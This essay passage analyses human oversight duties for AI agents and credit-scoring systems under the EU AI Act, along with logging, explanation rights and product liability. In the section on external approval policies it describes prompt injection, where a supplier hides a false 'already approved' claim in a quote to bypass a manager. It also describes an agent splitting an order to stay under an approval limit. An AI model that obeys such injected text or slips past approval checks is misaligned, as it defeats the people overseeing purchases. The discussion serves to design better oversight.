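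The criticism is strongest for agents with open-ended access to a browser or a computer. Only a few of the chair agent's 40 steps commit the company to anything, and those can all pass through the company's ordering and payment software. A manager can stop an order there without following the agent's reasoning in real time, so Article 14's requirement that people can override outputs is fairly easy to meet for an agent of this kind. The requirement that they can detect anomalies is harder to meet, because it is much harder for her to detect faults in the earlier steps, such as the misread delivery time.

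Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act does not require deployers to implement the oversight measures their vendors specify. They accept that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but doubt that this duty clearly covers complex oversight mechanisms. Wojdyło reads the duty as covering oversight measures, which is more persuasive when the measure is a simple rule, such as requiring a manager to approve every order above €10,000.

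Finally, they argue that many vendors build an agent on another company's model and depend on that company for information about how the model behaves. The Act's disclosure rules do not guarantee vendors enough detail for hands-on oversight, which makes it harder for a vendor to show that its agent asks for help when it should.

### Approval as part of a policy

Others try to make the duty workable by having something outside the agent decide when it must stop. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that human approval is a step a governance system can call for, not a governance system in its own right. The important choices are when to ask a person, what to show them and what their approval permits.

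One proposal is a policy that software checks before each step an agent takes. The policy calculates the probability that the next step would break a rule, based on which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it proposes to do next, and the state of the organisation. The agent's history is essential because steps that are harmless alone can be harmful together. For example, an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email may leak what it read.

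The purchasing agent could do something similar by reading confidential quotes from six suppliers and then writing to one of them to negotiate. The message looks ordinary, so a check on that step alone would pass it. A policy that also covers the agent's earlier steps can detect that the agent has seen the other five suppliers' prices, and can require a manager to read the message before it is sent.

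Kaptein and colleagues classify checks inside an agent as self-regulation, because nobody can audit, update or enforce them independently of the agent. Outsiders can also mislead the agent. In one of their scenarios, an agent follows instructions hidden in a customer's support ticket. A supplier could likewise hide a sentence in its quote saying that the buyer has already approved the order. If the agent decides when to ask a manager, a supplier who misleads the agent can also keep the manager from seeing the order. Loan applicants have fewer ways to mislead a conventional credit model, so the case for an external trigger is even stronger for agents.

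The proposal is conceptual and has no experimental results, and Kaptein and colleagues say that calibrating risk remains an open problem. If the policy puts the probability of a violation at 2% when it is really 20%, the agent will again proceed without human approval, this time because of an error in the policy rather than in the agent. However, an external policy is easier to inspect and correct, and it can apply the same rules to every agent in the company.

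### What happens when nobody answers

The €50,000 rule for purchase orders in *SARC* also covers the case in which no manager answers. Suppose the agent proposes an order of €60,000:

1. Before the order goes out, separate code checks whether the agent is trying to create a purchase order and whether the amount is at least €50,000.
2. Both are true, so the code holds the order and sends it to the procurement managers.
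3. If a manager approves, the order proceeds. If she changes it, the code checks the new version again. If she refuses, the agent has to make another plan.
4. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the code denies the order and ends the run.
5. The system records each step and the rule that applied.

The €18,000 chair order would go through without human approval. In the example, the company chooses the limit and the window with its lawyers and the responsible business unit, because Article 14 sets neither number. A record with no violations shows only that the system followed the company's choices. SARC expressly does not certify legal compliance.

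The denial in the fourth step prevents a shortage of managers from removing human review. Denying a purchase usually does little harm, since the company can order again the next day, but a hospital that needs a medicine that night would want someone on duty.

A time limit also lets a company calculate whether it has enough managers. SARC uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that orders arrive at random. Suppose six large orders arrive per hour and a single manager takes five minutes on average to review one. She is busy only half the time, but an order still waits five minutes on average before she opens it. The average answer therefore takes ten minutes, which is the whole time limit. This calculation treats orders that time out as if they stayed in the queue. With a second manager, the average wait before review drops to about 20 seconds. If the company instead keeps one manager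 and requires approval for smaller orders too, so that nine arrive per hour, the average wait rises to 15 minutes and many orders will fail before anyone reads them.

This is a useful test of whether oversight is effective. A company that chooses a limit must also choose how many people will handle the resulting requests, and an auditor can compare the two. The same calculation would work for the lender's queue.

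In a simulated purchasing task, SARC's design allowed no violations of its strictest rules when the software could check those rules exactly. This is roughly what one would expect, since the code is built to block whatever the rules forbid. The simulation does not show how well the design would work in a real company, where the hard part is writing the right rules.

The €50,000 rule can miss a large purchase split into smaller orders. When a manager refuses the €60,000 order, the agent makes another plan and may propose two orders of €30,000, each below the limit. The agent need not be evading her, because splitting the order might suit two delivery addresses. A rule based on the agent's history, like those Kaptein and colleagues propose, would add the orders together. SARC can accommodate such a rule because its conditions may refer to the current state as well as the proposed action.

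A cap on the total payment is simpler still. IMDA describes one for a payroll agent from the company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the combined bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and hardware outside the agent blocks anything above that amount. The agent can still make mistakes under the cap, such as paying the wrong person, but the cap limits the loss.

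SARC and IMDA differ on whether a language model should take part in the external check. SARC advises against asking another model whether an action is acceptable, because the second model is unpredictable in the same way as the first and slows every step. It recommends fixed rules, or a deterministic classifier where rules alone are not enough. IMDA accepts model-based safeguards where fixed rules cannot define the risk well, and also suggests using agents to monitor other agents. IMDA's approach is better for cases like the live fish order, since a model could recognise a strange order that no rule mentions. SARC's is better for large payments, because no model is needed to interpret an amount.

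## Records and responsibility when the system does not ask

One of the 45 applicants with misread payslips earns €3,100 a month and applies for a €12,000 loan. The software reads her income as €310, estimates p = 0.04 and refuses the loan with 0.96 confidence. No trigger fires, so nobody at the lender opens the file. She borrows from another company at 11% instead of 7%, which costs her about €1,400 more over five years.

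Both the vendor and the lender may have broken the AI Act, but showing this would require records of a case that no person saw. Most of the relevant duties start in December 2027, so suppose the refusal happens in 2028 and the exemption for older systems does not cover the software.

### What the vendor owed

The European Commission's *Article 9* page describes a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. The vendor must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, adopt measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Employers change their payslips often, so a vendor could hardly call a new layout unforeseeable. The duty covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce, which includes this one because software can refer files with unfamiliar layouts to a person.

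Article 9(8) also requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the vendor defined beforehand. These are pass marks for the test and are different from the lender's threshold of 0.9. Suppose the vendor allows at most 3% of the answers above 0.9 to be wrong. The 45 payslip errors are only 0.5% of the 9,000 unreferred answers, so the software could pass even if it misread every payslip in the new layout. To catch the fault, the vendor would need a separate pass mark for unfamiliar documents.

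According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life, and its instructions must declare that level. The Act does not clearly define accuracy, according to aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. With 480 errors in 10,000 applications, the vendor could declare 95.2%. It could also declare 98% for the answers above the threshold, which is more useful to a lender that does not read those answers.

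One wrong refusal does not prove a breach of Article 15, which requires appropriate accuracy rather than perfect accuracy. The applicant could better argue that the system was not "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies in its environment, such as a changed payslip. If the software continues to learn after the sale, the vendor must also address feedback loops. If the software treats refusals it did not refer to a person as correct examples, each refusal based on a misread payslip would make it more likely to refuse similar applicants.

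The instructions for use largely determine how responsibility is divided between vendor and lender. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what they must contain, including circumstances that may affect accuracy, the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. If the vendor tested only 40 payslip layouts and the instructions left this out, the vendor is probably in breach. If the instructions named the 40 layouts and told the lender to check a sample each month of refusals the system had not referred to a person, a lender that never did so is at fault, because deployers must follow the instructions.

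Article 72, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan*, requires the vendor to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how the system performs after the sale. This data may come from deployers, but if lenders using self-triggered review report only their reviewers' corrections, the vendor will learn only about the files the system referred.

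A vendor can also notice patterns that its customers cannot. If 20 lenders use the software and each gets two complaints about the same employer's payslips, each may dismiss them as isolated mistakes, but the vendor could connect all 40. The vendor must write a monitoring plan, and the European Union has told the Commission to adopt guidance and a template for such plans by 2 September 2027. That guidance would be a good place to require data on unreferred cases.

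### Why a log of referrals is not enough

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 12* page says these logs are for identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and for supporting monitoring by the vendor and the deployer. The page lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so the vendor of a credit-scoring system has to work out what to record.

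A vendor might therefore log only referrals, with the file number, the reviewer, the time and the decision. The lender could then show an inspector 1,000 reviewed files and 240 corrected errors, but the refused applicant would not appear in the log at all. It is hard to see how such a log could serve the purposes in Article 12, since it omits nine-tenths of what the system did. For her application, a useful record would look more like this:

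| Entry | Example | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Score and confidence | p = 0.04, confidence 0.96 | Whether the rule required a referral |
| Threshold in force that day | 0.90 | Whether somebody had changed it |
| Versions of the model and the trigger rules | Model 3.2, rules 7 | Which other applicants the same fault may have affected |
| Values read from the documents | Monthly income €310 | That the software misread the payslip |
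| Other triggers checked | Amount below €30,000, layout not checked | That no trigger covered unfamiliar layouts |

The score, threshold and versions show that the trigger worked as its designers intended in this case. To show that the refusal was wrong, the investigator needs the income the software read and the original payslip, because a sound refusal could have the same score.

Proof of oversight also requires records of what people did. The lender should be able to show who sampled the unreferred files, when, what they found, and whether they changed a trigger in response. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that outsiders cannot tell from a system's output whether an overseer is able to override the system. They can observe only procedure, such as whether a company assigned and trained someone, which the paper considers a poor proxy for that ability. A dated sample in which the overseer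 found four errors and reopened four cases is better evidence than a training certificate.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that a deployer must be able to show how it used, monitored and logged each system and how it escalated problems. Some deployers assume that all this is the vendor's job, which the IAPP piece describes as a misconception.

Deployers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it (European Commission, *Article 26*). Vendors have the same minimum under Article 19 (Springlex, *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*). Six months is short for lending, since the applicant might learn only a year later, from a dispute with her new lender, that her payslips cause trouble. A longer period is probably "appropriate", although data protection law prevents a lender from keeping everything indefinitely.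 Banks must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

Both duties cover only logs the company controls. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the lender may hold no logs, so its contract should guarantee access to records of cases the system did not refer to a human.

Article 26(5) gives the lender another reason to want those records, and perhaps a reason to avoid them. A deployer that has reason to believe the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, must inform the vendor and the authority and suspend use. A lender that never looks at the 9,000 may never have reason to believe this. The general duty to monitor counters this incentive, but the Act treats banks as fulfilling that duty if they comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law. For banks, then, much will depend on whether financial supervisors ask about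 unread refusals.

### What the applicant can find out

The lender must tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system to decide on her loan, or to help decide. If the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for an explanation. The lender must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. An honest account of the system's role should include the fact that its confidence score kept her file from going to a reviewer.

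Explanations matter because people can rarely challenge a decision they do not understand. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* says that an explanation is often a precondition for claiming compensation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. To do so, an applicant would need an explanation such as "We read your monthly income as €310" rather than "Your income was too low".

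Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR gives people information about the logic of solely automated decisions, so AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to remain secondary to the GDPR right. Article 86 may therefore add more for the lender's 1,000 referred applicants, because decisions about them are not solely automated if the reviewer takes a meaningful part.

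It is also doubtful that Article 86 helps anyone yet. The European Union postponed other provisions to December 2027 but not this one, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, in a version that predates the postponement, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the postponed provisions include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act. An applicant refused in December 2026 can rely more safely on the GDPR than on Article 86.

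If she suspects discrimination, a public body that protects fundamental rights may be able to obtain documentation that she cannot. Under the amended Article 77, it can request the documentation from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the vendor or the lender if necessary.

### Whether a failure to refer is a product defect

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, without requiring the injured person to prove negligence. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market or into service from that date. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, and a lender that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

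It will almost certainly not compensate the applicant, because it covers only three kinds of damage to individuals:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

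The directive's list of damage includes neither the €1,400 in extra interest nor the loss of a house to another buyer. The directive covers financial losses only if they result from damage on the list, such as wages lost after an injury. An applicant who developed diagnosed depression because of the refusal might have a claim, but she would have to connect the illness to the software.

If an AI system fails to refer a case to a human and someone is hurt, that failure could count as a product defect. Suppose a clinic's software renews prescriptions on its own when its confidence is high and sends other requests to a doctor. With high confidence, it renews a blood thinner for a patient who has started a painkiller that is dangerous to take with it, and he bleeds seriously. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider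 all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, any ability to keep learning, and whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. If the vendor advertised that its software sends risky combinations to a doctor, the patient has a strong case.

The claim against the vendor is weaker if the vendor promised only that the software would refer most doubtful requests. No trigger catches every error, so one miss does not establish a defect. The later release of a better version that would have referred the missed request does not establish one either.

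The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once he has presented enough to make his claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the vendor fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to protect against the risk in question, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the defect is established and typically causes such damage, the court must also presume the causal link. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The vendor may rebut any of these presumptions.

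The vendor must disclose evidence at its disposal, but if it never recorded unreferred renewals, it has none to hand over. The patient could argue instead that the software breached the AI Act, if the Act's high-risk rules apply to it. Article 14 is the better basis because it expressly aims to prevent risks to health and safety, whereas Article 12 is about traceability. A vendor without records also lacks its best means of rebutting a presumption, because it cannot show that the trigger worked.

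The refused applicant has to rely on other laws. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* recounts that the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove claims involving AI, but withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025. The Product Liability Directive leaves data protection law and national liability rules intact. If the lender had no valid exception under Article 22 of the GDPR, she could claim compensation under Article 82, but would have to show that the breach caused her loss. The record of an income of €310 would help her show that a reviewer would probably have approved the loan.

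### Who takes the blame

Organisations often look for a person to blame after a failure. Suppose a newspaper reports the 45 refusals and the lender dismisses the compliance officer it had named as overseer. She could open only referred files, had asked twice for a monthly sample of the others, and had no authority to order one. Melanie Fink calls someone in this position a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs the blame for failures they could not have prevented. Self-triggered review increases this risk because the system's own score determines which failures the overseer has any chance of preventing.

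In Baum and colleagues' theory, whoever sets the triggers answers for harm even without fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The theory concerns moral answerability, not legal liability. It also distinguishes failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and responsibility lies in a different place for each. In the payslip case, specification failed if nobody thought of a trigger for new layouts. Translation failed if somebody did but the software's settings did not reflect it. Compliance failed if the settings were right but the software did not follow them. If nobody ever read a sample, inspection failed as well.

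The two views are compatible as long as the person who answers for the triggers controls them. The committee, not the dismissed officer, had that control, since it chose 0.9 and refused her the sample. On Baum and colleagues' reasoning, its members should therefore answer for the 45 refusals. A company might misuse the theory by naming a junior employee as the person who "sets" the triggers. A fair test is whether that employee could have lowered the number of unread cases last month without anyone's permission, and had the staff to do it.

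The law partly supports this allocation. The AI Act places its duties on the vendor and the lender, and neither can discharge them by naming an employee. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person is not reduced because someone else's mistake contributed to the damage. The vendor of the prescription software therefore could not reduce the patient's claim by blaming an inattentive doctor at the clinic. It also could not exclude its liability to the patient by contract. These rules do not stop an employer from treating its overseer unfairly, which is a matter for employment law.

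### Enforcement so far

Articles 9 to 15 and Article 26 of the AI Act do not yet apply to credit-scoring systems, so no authority has enforced them against one. The existing cases come from data protection law.

The closest judgment on missing human review is from April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts by solely automated decisions because human involvement was little more than symbolic. The SCHUFA judgment later that year depended on how heavily banks relied on a score.

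In a case closer to the refused applicant's, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023 after the bank's software refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit score. The authority penalised the bank for failing to explain the refusal, not for leaving the decision to software.

None of these cases concerned self-triggered review. The Dutch data protection authority's opinion on tax returns did, but it was advice and penalised nobody.
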